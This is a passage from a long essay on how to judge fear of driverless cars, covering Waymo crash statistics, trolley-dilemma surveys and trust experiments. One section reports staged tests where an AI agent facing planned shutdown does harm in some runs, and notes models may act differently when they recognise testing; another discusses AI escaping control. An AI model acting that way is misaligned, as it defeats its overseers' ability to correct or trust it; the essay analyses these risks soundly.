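Even Waymo has driven too few miles for us to learn much from deaths alone. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the United States has had between 1.1 and 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles since 2014. At that rate, human drivers would have three or four fatal crashes in Waymo's 271.3 million miles, and a fleet that was twice as safe could easily have as many by bad luck.

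### An upper limit on forced choices

None of these sources counts forced choices between victims. Waymo sorts its crashes into eleven types, such as front-to-rear, intersection and pedestrian crashes, but none of the types depends on what else the car could have done. Police reports usually omit this information too, and nobody appears to have published a count of forced choices from a crash database.

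People do occasionally face such choices. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* (2018) describes a truck that lost its brakes on a hill in Ithaca, New York, in 2014. The driver had to choose between running over construction workers and hitting a café. He hit the café, killing a bartender. This case proves that the dilemma is possible, but we can't estimate from one case how often it occurs per mile driven.

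Suppose, for the sake of argument, that no Waymo car has ever faced such a choice. If the choices arise independently at a constant rate of *r* per million miles, the chance of seeing none in *n* million miles is:

P(none) = e^(−rn)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. That happens when *rn* equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3, so the bound is 3/*n*:

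3 ÷ 271.3 ≈ 0.011 per million miles, or one forced choice in about 90 million miles

This means that driverless cars in these cities do not face forced choices all the time. If such choices came once every 10 million miles, Waymo's cars should have faced about 27 by now, and the chance of facing none would be close to zero.

The bound is much less reassuring for a whole country. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so a rate of 0.011 forced choices per million miles would mean about 35,000 a year. Human drivers have fatal crashes at about the same rate, so Waymo's record cannot show that forced choices are rarer than fatal crashes. They very probably are, since most fatal crashes do not involve a forced choice. To show from mileage alone that forced choices are at most a hundredth as common as fatal crashes, a fleet would have to drive between 21 and 27 billion miles without one,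 80 to 100 times as far as Waymo has driven.

The assumption that no dilemmas occurred is easy to relax. Waymo says it had 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94.8%, which implies about 58 expected crashes and three actual ones. Any case in which a car had to kill or badly hurt someone whichever way it turned should be among those three. Even if all three were forced choices, the 95% upper bound would rise only to 0.029 per million miles, or one in 35 million miles. The count leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car and those for which the company could not get a police report. The bound also doesn't apply to other companies' cars, or to conditions that Waymo's cars have rarely met, such as heavy snow.

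### Rare, hard to detect and hard to act on

In *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, Julian De Freitas and his co-authors argue that the dilemmas are rare, that a car could not reliably tell when it was in one, and that it could not reliably carry out the right choice if it knew. Anthony and De Freitas wrote a shorter version for Axios, *Why the "trolley problem" is the wrong way to think about AVs*, which says there is no evidence that human drivers face instant choices between two fatal outcomes with no alternative. The Ithaca crash comes close to a counterexample, but their practical conclusion does not depend on such cases never happening.

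Detection errors matter more as dilemmas get rarer. If real dilemmas come once in 90 million miles, a detector that catches every one but raises a false alarm once in a million miles will raise about 90 false alarms for each real dilemma. A car that responded to every alarm by choosing a victim would hurt far more people than it saved. Some of the choices in published experiments also depend on facts that a car is very unlikely to be able to detect. Anthony and De Freitas think a car probably couldn't detect personal details, let alone tell an executive from a homeless man.

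A car with enough grip and time to choose whom it hits will often have enough to avoid hitting anyone. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, goes further and argues that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving. Tyres have limited grip, so a car that uses some of it to turn has less left for slowing down and may skid. The car also can't reliably predict what it will hit after it swerves. In the story of the ten pedestrians, the swerve is simply assumed to work.

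Roff also argues that a system that learns by trial and error might need hundreds or thousands of practice dilemmas, and that someone would have to decide in advance which outcomes to reward. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University let a drone crash more than 11,500 times so that it could learn to navigate. Such practice can teach a machine to avoid walls, but it can't teach a machine whom it ought to hit unless the designers already know the answer.

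Companies don't seem to find the scenarios useful either. Martinho, Herber and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry*, found that company reports did not address trolley cases directly. We would expect this if De Freitas and his co-authors are right, though companies might also avoid the subject because it is bad publicity.

All this is a strong argument against programming cars to rank people by age or occupation, but a weaker one against choices that depend on things a car can see. Goodall, in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020), considers a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. A car programmed to minimise injury would hit the rider with the helmet, and so punish the one who took more care. Goodall accepts that such situations are rare and wants engineers to focus mainly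 on managing risk, but he also thinks a sophisticated crash-avoidance system should have a defensible response to them.

### How ordinary driving distributes risk

The main reply to De Freitas and his co-authors is that the moral question remains even without the dilemmas. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (2019), call their version of this question the statistical trolley problem. When a car overtakes a cyclist with a truck on the car's other side, moving away from the cyclist within its lane makes the cyclist safer but brings the passenger closer to the truck. Nearly every time, nobody gets hurt whichever position the car takes, so no single journey contains a dilemma.

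The effect of this choice shows up only in totals over many manoeuvres. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in ten million of them, cars that keep nearer the truck injure six passengers and two cyclists, while cars that keep nearer the cyclist injure two passengers and six cyclists. Both policies injure eight people, but whoever wrote the software has determined, perhaps without noticing, whether most of them are passengers or cyclists.

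The bull bar in the paper's title is a metal frame on the front of a vehicle that protects it and makes collisions worse for pedestrians. It is hard to prove that a particular pedestrian would have lived without one, but regulators could see the harm in the statistics and restrict the bars. Bonnefon and colleagues think we can treat the software of driverless cars the same way.

Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, make a similar argument about safety distances, and say that "hitting the brakes" does not solve the problem. By the time the car needs to brake, as Davnall advises, it has already divided the risk among road users through the distance it keeps from each of them. In a representative survey in Germany, Krügel and Uhl asked people to choose manoeuvres for a driverless car on an interactive picture of the traffic. Respondents did not simply minimise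 the chance of a collision, and they were willing to accept some risk themselves to protect others.

Uncertainty also changes people's answers to more conventional dilemmas, which we would not learn from a story that tells readers exactly who will die. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) describes an experiment in which staying in lane carried a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of hitting a pedestrian. When the chance of hitting a bystander by swerving was unknown, people preferred the car to stay in its lane even at 80%.

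The statistical trolley problem therefore gives good reason to ask the public about trade-offs, but little reason to fear them. Readers of the swerving car story may correctly conclude that someone at a software company is deciding how to divide up risk, but the crash figures show that the car is unlikely to sacrifice them on the way to work.

### AI agents and the missing half of the calculation

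AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, have no equivalent of miles driven without incident. What researchers have instead is staged tests, such as one in which an agent learns that its operators plan to shut it down. A test of this kind can show how often the agent does harm once it is in the situation. The risk in ordinary use also depends on how often the situation comes up:

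P(harm from this situation) = P(situation) × P(harm | situation)

The last term is the chance of harm once the situation arises, and it is the only term that a staged test estimates. Say an agent does harm in 30% of test runs, and a situation like the one in the test comes up once in ten million real tasks. The chance of harm in an average task is then 0.3 × 0.0000001, or three in 100 million. A headline that read "turns on its operators 30% of the time" would overstate that risk ten-million-fold.

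But three in 100 million is not necessarily small. If people gave such agents a billion tasks a day, they could expect about 30 harmful acts daily. A user deciding whether to let an agent sort their email cares about the risk per task, whereas a regulator cares about the total, so the same test result could reasonably alarm them to different degrees.

Even the part that the test measures is uncertain, since a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, and researchers often look for the situations most likely to produce harm. The chance of the situation arising is even harder to estimate, because a criminal can deliberately put an agent in it, whereas brake failures in cars are accidents. The frequency also changes when companies give agents access to more accounts or let them run for longer. A developer could estimate it roughly by searching records of real use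 for similar situations, but outsiders rarely have access to those records.

We can't judge from a staged test whether public fear is excessive or justified without some estimate of how often the situation arises. The test does show that the behaviour is possible, which will give some readers good reason to worry more than they did.

### Events that have never happened

Both parts of the calculation are missing for an AI that escapes control and causes human extinction. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from a reference class, a group of similar drivers whose accidents it can count. Human extinction has no such class. People have suggested comparing advanced AI with earlier technologies, which humanity survived, or with the arrival of a more capable species, which other species often did not survive. These comparisons give very different estimates of the risk, and data cannot show which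 is right.

The absence of past disasters is very weak evidence about the risk of extinction from AI. Researchers have worked on AI since about 1956, so the rule used above for cars gives an upper bound of 3 ÷ 70, or roughly 4% a year, on the rate of extinction. A bound that high is not reassuring. The calculation also assumes that the programs of the 1960s were as dangerous as the systems people will build next, which is implausible. And anyone alive to check the record will find no extinction in it, however high the risk was.

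So how much evidence should a warning need? Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues that it depends on what would happen if the warning were true. The more disastrous the outcome, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. In terms of expected value, a precaution is worth taking if the probability of the disaster times the loss is greater than the cost of the precaution, which means:

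probability > cost of precaution ÷ loss

Suppose a precaution would certainly prevent a disaster but would do as much harm as a thousand deaths. If the disaster would kill a million people, the precaution is worth taking when the disaster's probability is above one in 1,000. That threshold falls to one in eight million if the disaster would kill all eight billion people.

Price criticizes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" from AI and called for serious discussion of present harms. He argues that dismissing a real danger and fearing a false one are not equally bad mistakes. An emergency room tests many healthy people to avoid missing a heart attack, and a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. In his view, people who want to set aside warnings of extinction bear a much heavier burden of proof,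 even if they are experts.

Price's historical example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about seals in cold weather. NASA's management said it was aiming for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about one in 100. Price suggests using the risk of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that might threaten the whole species.

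One objection is that nobody has an objective probability for such a comparison. Price answers that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to draw on either, and that people who manage risks routinely have to work with rough expert judgments. Another objection is that if tiny probabilities matter, anyone can block anything by describing a big enough catastrophe. Price thinks this point is reasonable but irrelevant to AI, because experts give probabilities that are far from tiny.

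He is right about the numbers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues reported a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. These estimates are rough. Other respondents were asked about the same outcome happening because humans could not control AI, and their median was 10% even though the question was narrower, which suggests that experts are also prone to the conjunction fallacy. But even if the 5% estimate is a thousand times too high, the chance is one in 20,000, which is still 500 times Price's limit.

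This makes it very difficult to show that someone who fears an AI catastrophe is too afraid, but it doesn't make a vivid story evidence. Price asks us to listen to people with relevant expertise, and a film about a malevolent computer is not expert testimony. His principle also sets a threshold for taking a warning seriously without settling how to respond. Even a very low probability of catastrophe may justify funding a study of AI risk, while a worldwide ban on the technology would need a stronger case because it would cost far more and might not work.

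### Whether fear should follow expected deaths

The standard for excessive fear so far has been the number of people likely to die or get hurt. Sunstein defends a similar standard in *Risk and Reason* (2002) and *Laws of Fear* (2005), where he argues that much public fear comes from misjudging or neglecting probabilities, and that governments should use expert cost-benefit analysis to keep it in check. Misplaced fear can cause deaths. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 extra people died on the roads over the next year. Someone who takes a more dangerous human-driven taxi because of a story about a self-driving car swerving may be making a similar mistake.

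Sunstein counts fear among the harms a government should try to reduce, because it is unpleasant and changes what people do. He also accepts that democracies should respond to people's values, but he thinks apparent values are often mistakes about facts. For instance, people say they object to involuntary risks, but almost any risk can be avoided by giving something up. He thinks we should ask how much people would have to give up and whether they understood the risk they were taking.

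Paul Slovic, who helped develop the research on dread, thinks this gives the experts too much credit. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), he granted that lay people sometimes lack information about hazards, but argued that their idea of risk is richer than the experts' and covers legitimate concerns that expert assessments leave out. These concerns include whether people can control a danger, whether they agreed to it, and whether those who bear it also benefit.

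He also argues that counting deaths already involves a value judgment. Between 1950 and 1970, American coal mines became much safer measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but slightly more dangerous measured by deaths per miner. Both figures are correct, but a mine owner might care more about the first and a miner about the second. Counting deaths per mile also involves a value judgment, because it treats a death as equally bad whether the victim chose to ride in the car or was standing on the pavement.

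Suppose human drivers in some city kill 60 people in cars and 40 pedestrians a year, and driverless cars would kill five people in cars and 45 pedestrians. The change would halve the number of deaths. It would also make walking more dangerous so that riding could become safer, and a pedestrian who objected to that would not have made any error of arithmetic. (Waymo's cars have so far done nothing like this. They have had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had, and 86% fewer that injured cyclists.)

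*Fear of Democracy* (2006), a review of Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* by the legal scholar Dan Kahan, Slovic and others, argues more radically that people judge risks according to their vision of a good society. Those who prize individual freedom and private enterprise tend to play down the dangers of industry, while egalitarians, who blame industry for inequality, tend to stress them. The review concludes that Sunstein's experts would be overruling citizens' values while claiming only to correct their miscalculations. If the same is true of driverless cars, some of the fear is an objection to giving a few technology companies control of the streets.

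Sunstein replied in *Misfearing* (2006) that cultural influence of this kind is mostly another way people get facts wrong. He seems to be right about this. Someone who dislikes technology companies might therefore believe that driverless cars crash more often than human drivers do. The dislike may be reasonable, but the belief is false for Waymo's cars, and a story that strengthened it would distort the person's view of the risk. Slovic's concerns are harder to dismiss, because a person can hold them and still have all the numbers right.

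That suggests a test for any fear that remains among people who understand and believe the accurate figures. If giving them more control or a say in the rules reduces the fear, it looks much more like a value than a mistake. If not, it might be probability neglect and would be hard to defend as a considered judgment.

### How much safer people want the cars to be

Peng Liu and colleagues tried to measure how far people depart from the standard of equal deaths. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), they surveyed 499 people, asking some about self-driving vehicles and others about human-driven ones. They recorded what share of each group accepted traffic risks of various sizes, fitted a curve for each kind of vehicle, and compared the risks that equal shares of people would accept.

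Respondents would tolerate the risk from self-driving vehicles only if they were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. About half hoped for a risk a hundred times lower than the current one. Because the survey stated how large the risk was, this stricter standard is unlikely to come from overestimating how often self-driving vehicles crash, unless respondents disbelieved the figures. The survey cannot show whether the standard reflects a considered view about control or just a bad feeling about robots.

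On Waymo's figures, its cars are 5.6 times as safe as human drivers for crashes with any injury and about 19 times as safe for crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The second figure is based on only three Waymo crashes, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 7 to more than 90. By IIHS's broader count of crashes that people would report to the police, the cars are only about three times as safe. Waymo may well have passed the level that Liu's respondents would tolerate, but it has not shown that it meets the hundredfold standard. The comparison is rough because these measures may not match the risks that the respondents had in mind.

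German policy sets a much lower standard. Bonnefon and colleagues quote the country's ethics code for automated driving, which says that licensing the cars is not justifiable unless they promise "at least a diminution in harm". A car 10% safer than human drivers could meet that condition and still be far too dangerous for most of the people in Liu's survey.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan attribute the high demands mainly to bias. *How safe is safe enough?* (2021) reports three preregistered studies with 4,566 participants, many of whom would not want a driverless car unless it met extremely high safety standards. One reason was a general reluctance to rely on algorithms. Another was that people tend to think they drive better than average, so a car that is safer than the average driver does not seem safer than they are. The researchers found both tendencies hard to overcome.

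But some of these people may be right about their driving. Imagine 100 drivers over some period. Ten are reckless and have ten crashes each, and the other 90 have one each. The average is 1.9, so 90 drivers are safer than average. A car that has 1.5 crashes would reduce the total if it replaced everyone, but it would be more dangerous than most of the people it replaced. Waymo's human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, and the company says it is difficult to build one without them because nobody knows how many miles people drive while impaired. A sober, attentive driver who wants a car to be several times safer than average could therefore be asking only that it drive as well as they do.

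## Driverless-car dilemmas and willingness to ride or buy

People might refuse to buy a driverless car even if it drove several times more safely than they do. They might object to the rule it follows when a crash is bound to hurt someone, such as sacrificing its passenger to save more pedestrians. Or hearing about such crashes might put them off, whatever the rule. Researchers have varied the rule many times, but they have hardly ever varied whether people hear about a dilemma at all.

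### Approving of a car and refusing to buy it

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) report six surveys of 1,928 Americans in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, the preprint of their *Science* paper. In the first survey, of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants also rated how cars should be programmed, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and how they thought cars actually would be programmed. The median was 85 for the first rating and only 70 for the second. On the whole, then, these participants expected cars to favour their passengers more than they should, rather than to be too ready to sacrifice them.

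Respondents were less enthusiastic about buying a car that would sacrifice its passengers. In the third survey, 259 people imagined riding with someone else, in some versions a family member. On a 100-point scale, their median likelihood of buying was 50 for a car that protected its passengers even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians, and 19 for a car that would sacrifice them and their relative. They still rated that sacrifice as more moral than not.

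In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several rules for the car. A rule that killed the passenger to save ten pedestrians got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but 33 when participants considered buying the car themselves. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, a situation in which everyone would be better off if everyone cooperated, but each person is tempted to let others do the cooperating.

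Governments often solve social dilemmas by making cooperation compulsory, so in the sixth survey the researchers asked 393 people about cars that the law required to minimise casualties. The median likelihood of buying was 59 without the regulation and 21 with it. They called this a huge gap, but warned that it reflected very early opinion on a new public issue and might not last.

These results are good evidence that people care about the rule once they are thinking about it. They are much weaker evidence of what people would actually buy, partly because the same participants rated both cars, which draws attention to the one difference between them. And because everyone read a dilemma, the results can't show whether the dilemma itself put anyone off. The passenger-protecting car was rated 50. If people who had read no crash story would have rated an ordinary driverless car 70, that would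 suggest the story had lowered the rating, but if they would have rated it 50, the story had no effect.

If the reluctance is real, it could lead to more road deaths. *Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), an economics working paper, uses game theory to study a regulator's trade-off, in which a rule that minimises harm in a crash also makes people less willing to adopt cars that crash less often. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a country has 40,000 road deaths a year, driverless cars would prevent 80% of them if everyone used one, and a harm-minimising rule would save another 100 people. If the lives saved rise in proportion to the share of drivers who switch, the rule would increase deaths overall if it deterred more than about 0.3% of drivers from switching.

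Half of drivers switch, without the rule: 0.50 × 32,000 = 16,000 lives saved

49% switch, with the rule: 0.49 × (32,000 + 100) = 15,729 lives saved

If the rule deterred one driver in a hundred from buying a driverless car, 271 more people would die, far more than the rule saves. When forced choices are rarer, the rule can save fewer lives, so losing fewer buyers is enough to cancel its benefit.

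### Imagining yourself as the pedestrian

The gap between approving and buying may depend on how the story is told. Martin, Kusev and van Schaik, in a psychology paper also called *Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that the 2015 scenarios put the reader inside the car, although people who buy cars also walk. They randomly gave 300 people one of four versions of the story. In two versions, the person at risk was the passenger. In the other two, that person could be either the passenger or one of the ten pedestrians. One version in each pair was about the reader and the other was about a stranger. Participants then divided an imaginary £50,000 between a car that would swerve and one that would stay on course.

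The inconsistency disappeared when people could imagine themselves as either a passenger or a pedestrian. They judged the car that saved the ten to be more moral and were also more willing to buy it. Martin and colleagues describe the two roles as equally likely. A person's own chance of dying is then the same under either rule, so self-interest favors neither and people can choose based on the number of lives saved.

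This is a sensible way to find out which rule people consider fair, but it is less clear that it predicts what they will buy. When people are on foot, the danger usually comes from other people's cars. A selfish buyer could therefore want every other car to spare pedestrians and still choose one that puts its passenger first, and the retold story makes that option harder to notice. Even so, the experiment shows that people's reluctance to buy a self-sacrificing car changes with which victim they imagine being.

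Gill tried several other ways to close the gap. He randomly assigned participants to different versions of a question about whether a car should protect passengers, protect pedestrians or give neither priority. More people put passengers first when the car was for their own use, whether bought or rented, than when the question was about driverless cars in general. Telling buyers that most people had chosen otherwise made no difference, nor did making "no priority" the default or saying that other people would be able to see their choice. However, the choice was hypothetical and nobody was actually watching, so the study was a weak test of whether wanting to look good changes what people choose.

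The people keenest to buy a driverless car, about 24% of the sample, showed no such gap. They were more likely than others to want passengers put first, in other people's cars as well as their own. A manufacturer that listened mainly to its likely first customers might therefore build a car that favors its passengers more than the wider public would approve of.

*Understanding Passenger Acceptance of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) found less selfishness than the 2015 surveys. Participants imagined themselves as passengers. When the choice was between one passenger and one pedestrian, they were more willing to use and trust a car that protected them. But when several pedestrians were in danger, participants in most conditions had no preference between a car that protected its passenger, one that protected others and one that chose at random, perhaps because concern for themselves and concern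 for the larger number roughly cancelled out. This second result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people will reject any car that might sacrifice them.

### Trusting a car that shares your moral views

If people distrust a car because they reject its rule, they should trust it more when it makes the choice they would have made. Ryosuke Yokoi and Kazuya Nakayachi tested this in six experiments in Japan, collected in Yokoi's doctoral thesis, *自動運転車に対する信頼の規定因の検討*. Participants said what they wanted a machine to do in a dilemma. They then read that it had made either the same choice or the opposite one, and answered three questions about how much they trusted it.

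The dilemmas require a choice between a utilitarian option, which saves more people, and a deontological one, which avoids deliberately harming anyone. Yokoi and Nakayachi (2021) reported the first three experiments in *Trust in Autonomous Cars*.

| Participants | Dilemma | Majority preference | Did agreement raise trust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 students | Hit five people, or change lanes and hit one | Save the five (about 80%) | Yes |
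| 71 students | Hit five people, or change lanes and hit a woman and baby | Stay in lane (about 80%) | No clear effect |
| 196 students | Same as above | Stay in lane (about 60%) | No clear effect |
| 270 students | Hit two people, or change lanes and hit one | Save the two (about 70%) | Yes |
| 605 graduates | Medical AI treats one patient already in hospital, or two who arrive later | Treat the one (about 80%) | Yes |
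| 609 graduates | Hit five people, or change lanes and hit a woman and baby | Not given | Yes |

The last experiment repeated the dilemma that had shown no clear effect, with many more people. This time agreement raised trust whichever choice the participant preferred, so the earlier samples may have been too small. Yokoi and Nakayachi (2021), who reported the experiment in *Trust in autonomous cars*, also found a reason agreement might not be enough. Participants thought that a driverless car, unlike a human driver, could not feel sympathy for the victims, and this appeared to lower their trust in it.

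Manufacturers would also find these results hard to use. Most participants wanted the car to change lanes in one story and stay in lane in another, so a car that followed a single simple rule would eventually disappoint many of them. Yokoi acknowledges this problem and the more basic limit that the experiments never compared moral agreement with safety or driving skill. Agreement may raise trust but matter far less than the crash rate.

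Chen, Zu and Song (2023), in *Research on the influence and mechanism of human–vehicle moral matching on trust*, got a different result in China. They chose 200 people with strongly utilitarian or strongly deontological views and showed them a video in which a car hit either five people or one. Trust was highest, at 3.80 out of 5, among utilitarians who saw the car stay on course and hit the five. Utilitarians who saw it hit the one person, the choice that matched their own view, rated their trust at 3.36. Chen and colleagues attributed this to selfishness, but everyone at risk was on the road, so a selfish viewer had no obvious reason to prefer either car. They also reported 93 utilitarians in one place and 106 in another. Given these problems, the six Japanese experiments deserve more weight.

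People might also object to a machine making these choices at all. To test this, Caro-Burnett and Kaneko (2021), in *Is Society Ready for A.I. Ethical Decision Making?*, had people in several countries rate a driver's decisions in 15 crashes from one to five stars. Some participants read that the driver was human and others that it was an AI. On average, they rated the AI no worse than the human. But when the researchers then asked directly whether drivers or AI should be allowed to make ethical decisions, participants were more negative about AI.

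Caro-Burnett and Kaneko think the direct question measured what people believed society would accept, as well as their own views. If so, a poll about machine ethics in general may find more hostility than people show towards a particular decision. This fits poorly with the claim that concrete dilemmas turn people against the machines, since the aversion appeared in answers to the abstract question. It doesn't refute the claim, because everyone had already rated the crashes before they answered that question.

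Their second experiment, which had 563 participants according to Hiroshima University's *Researchers study society's readiness for AI ethical decision making*, tested whether the way AI drivers are introduced affects how people rate their decisions. Before giving their ratings, some people voted in a pretend referendum on whether to allow AI drivers, and others were told that the government had already decided to allow them. Telling people that AI was being introduced tended to improve ratings in Japan and the United States and worsen them in Bolivia and India, where the researchers consider political institutions weaker. Among people who were initially opposed, ratings improved if they were given a vote and worsened if the policy was imposed. Some apparent distrust of the car may therefore be distrust of whoever is introducing it.

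### What people worry about when they have a list

All these experiments rest on the assumption that the dilemma matters to buyers. Gill tested that assumption in the survey where 1,006 Americans divided 100 points among ten challenges by importance.

| Challenge | Average points |
|---|---|
| Harming the passenger or the pedestrian | 13.8 |
| Bad weather | 12.1 |
| Recognising objects | 11.4 |
| Driving in inner cities | 10.0 |
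| Protecting the young or the old | 9.8 |
| Legal liability for harm | 9.6 |
| Recognising people's gestures | 9.6 |
| Who pays traffic fines | 8.5 |
| Data privacy | 8.2 |
| What to do at yellow lights | 7.0 |

Gill thinks the dilemma came first because it provokes strong feelings, which lead people to neglect how rarely it would happen. But the choice between young and old is also a matter of life and death, and it got slightly less than an even share. If vividness were enough to dominate people's thinking, we would expect that dilemma to score well too. The top-ranked dilemma differs in that the person filling in the survey could be the passenger.

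The dilemma's small lead over bad weather is partly due to how the list is divided. Four of the ten entries concern whether the car can drive competently, and together they got 43 points. Someone who mainly doubted the engineering had to spread that worry over four entries, while someone afraid of being sacrificed could put it all into one. If the list had a single entry for "driving safely", the dilemma might well have finished a distant second.

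Participants had also just read a description of every challenge and had to answer questions about each correctly before continuing. The results therefore show how much weight people give the dilemma when they have just read about it, but not whether car shoppers would think of it on their own. Asking an open question before participants read anything would be a better way to find out.

High scores for a rare event also don't prove that people neglect probability. Gill told participants that some challenges were less likely than others and let them judge how much this mattered. A person can reasonably care more about a remote chance of being killed on purpose than about frequent trouble at yellow lights.

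Gill repeated the survey with 672 business students at a Canadian university, who divided the points according to risk instead of importance. The dilemma again came first, significantly ahead of each of the other nine. This makes it unlikely that the first result was a fluke or depended on the word "important". But the students were given the same list and the same reading, so the replication has the same weaknesses. Again, it made no difference whether participants had taken part in earlier dilemma studies, although 87% of the students never had.

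Survey participants rated their likelihood of buying a driverless car at an average of 4.1 on a nine-point scale. Gill used a stepwise regression to find what predicted this rating. The method adds possible predictors to a statistical model one at a time and keeps those that improve it. Of the ten challenges, only the passenger-or-pedestrian dilemma stayed in the model. People who gave it more points said they were less likely to buy the car.

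The dilemma may put buyers off, or people who already dislike the idea of driverless cars may find it a good reason to give. The points also have to add up to 100, so anyone who gives the dilemma fewer must give something else more. If technology enthusiasts want the cars and also find the engineering problems more interesting, they would give the dilemma fewer points, and it would predict lower interest without causing it. Stepwise regression makes such findings less secure because it searches through many possible predictors and tends to overstate the ones it picks.

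### Messages about the car's character

A dilemma could reduce acceptance in two steps. It could make people doubt the car's integrity, and that doubt could make them less willing to use the car. There is experimental evidence for the second step. In a preregistered experiment in spring 2020, researchers randomly gave 939 Americans one of eight short messages about a driverless car or its manufacturer. Some messages described the car or company as open, concerned for the public and caring about passengers' safety, while others said it was none of these. Some described it as technically competent, others as incompetent.

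People who read that the car or company had integrity scored 4.76 on intention to adopt a driverless car, and those who read the opposite scored 4.34. This effect was modest, explaining about 1.7% of the variation in intention. The people who read about integrity were also somewhat more supportive of policies to allow the cars. Whether the message was about the vehicle or its maker made no detectable difference, which is surprising if we think only people and organisations can have integrity.

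Describing the car as competent rather than incompetent also raised intentions, by 0.60, while the manufacturer's competence had no clear effect. So the experiment gives no reason to think that people care about a car's principles instead of its driving. The two also overlap, since a car that "cares about passenger safety" sounds like a safer car.

None of the messages was neutral, so we can't tell whether the favourable ones won people over or the unfavourable ones put them off. None contained a dilemma either. The story of the ten pedestrians doesn't describe the car as dishonest or uncaring, so if a message that does has only a modest effect, the story might have less. But a story about being killed by your own car is more memorable than a list of a company's faults.

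### A simulated ride and four endings

In *Let the Driver off the Hook?*, Kuhn, Reit and colleagues (2024) tried to make the experience more real by giving each of 33 people an eight-minute simulated ride in a fully autonomous car. The participants were all from a university environment, with an average age of 27. The simulator had a proper car seat and three curved screens. Afterwards, they looked at pictures on a computer of a child with a football jumping into the car's path, with a truck coming the other way and an elderly person on the pavement.

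Each participant saw all four endings of the story in random order. The participant died in one, the elderly person in another and the child in a third. In the fourth, the car stopped and nobody was hurt.

| Ending | Fear | Intention to use a driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Participant dies | 2.80 | 3.17 |
| Elderly person dies | 2.98 | 3.39 |
| Child dies | 3.10 | 3.15 |
| Car stops safely | 1.54 | 4.97 |

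The deaths had a large effect on both answers. Who died had no statistically significant effect on intention to use, although a sample of 33 could easily be too small to detect a moderate difference. This pattern looks more like a reaction to a car that kills somebody than a worry mainly about a car that sacrifices its owner.

This is probably the closest that research has come to comparing a dilemma with no dilemma, but it still falls well short of that comparison. People may prefer the car that stops in time because it has shown that it can brake competently. Everyone also saw all four endings, which makes the safe one look especially attractive. Kuhn and colleagues did not report how willing people were, straight after the ride, to use the car. That rating could have shown whether the deaths lowered people's willingness or the safe stop raised it.

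Kuhn and colleagues hoped that brain activity and facial expressions would reveal feelings that people might not admit to in a questionnaire. The usable brain recordings, from 18 people, showed no significant difference between the endings. Facial-expression software did not detect any emotion in more than two of the 12 people filmed, and they suspect that still pictures were too dull to produce visible reactions. The evidence for fear therefore comes entirely from what participants said.

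Asia Business Daily's *Can We Trust AI Decisions in Autonomous Vehicles?* describes Korean research in which passengers' trust and their ethical choices in accident scenarios could vary with the kind of voice guidance the car gave. If a detail as small as the car's voice can change people's answers, it is risky to treat their response to any one simulated crash as a measure of how they feel about the rule.

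### The experiment that seems to be missing

Testing the claim that publicity about dilemmas breeds distrust requires comparing people who have read a dilemma with similar people who haven't. Few if any published studies seem to have randomly assigned people to these two groups and then measured their trust in driverless cars. The surveys and experiments on the car's rule gave every participant a dilemma, and the research on messages about integrity didn't use dilemmas at all.

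Similar experiments have tested how a car's performance affects trust. In *Anticipated emotions associated with trust in autonomous vehicles* (2022), some participants read negative facts about driverless cars and watched a video of one failing to handle a situation. Others read positive facts and watched a car succeed. The researchers then measured their trust. Replacing the failure with a dilemma and the success with neutral material would come close to the missing test.

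The test would not need to be expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size *d* between two groups, at the usual threshold for statistical significance, researchers need roughly this many people in each:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Detecting a small effect (*d* = 0.2) would take 392 people per group. Adding a third group to read accurate crash figures would bring the total to just under 1,200. Gill recruited 1,169 people for his main survey, before exclusions, and paid them £1 each.

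Without such an experiment, the effect of these dilemmas on adoption remains disputed. Furey and Hill blame the Moral Machine for needless resistance to the cars. Rafiee, Breakey and colleagues gave Australians six dilemmas in *People's Perception and Expectation of Moral Settings in Autonomous Vehicles*. They suggest that such questionnaires would encourage adoption by making people curious about how the cars could be programmed, but they didn't test this. Both views could be right about different readers, since some may feel reassured that somebody is thinking about the problem, while others learn of a danger they had never considered.

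### The prediction that dilemmas would slow adoption

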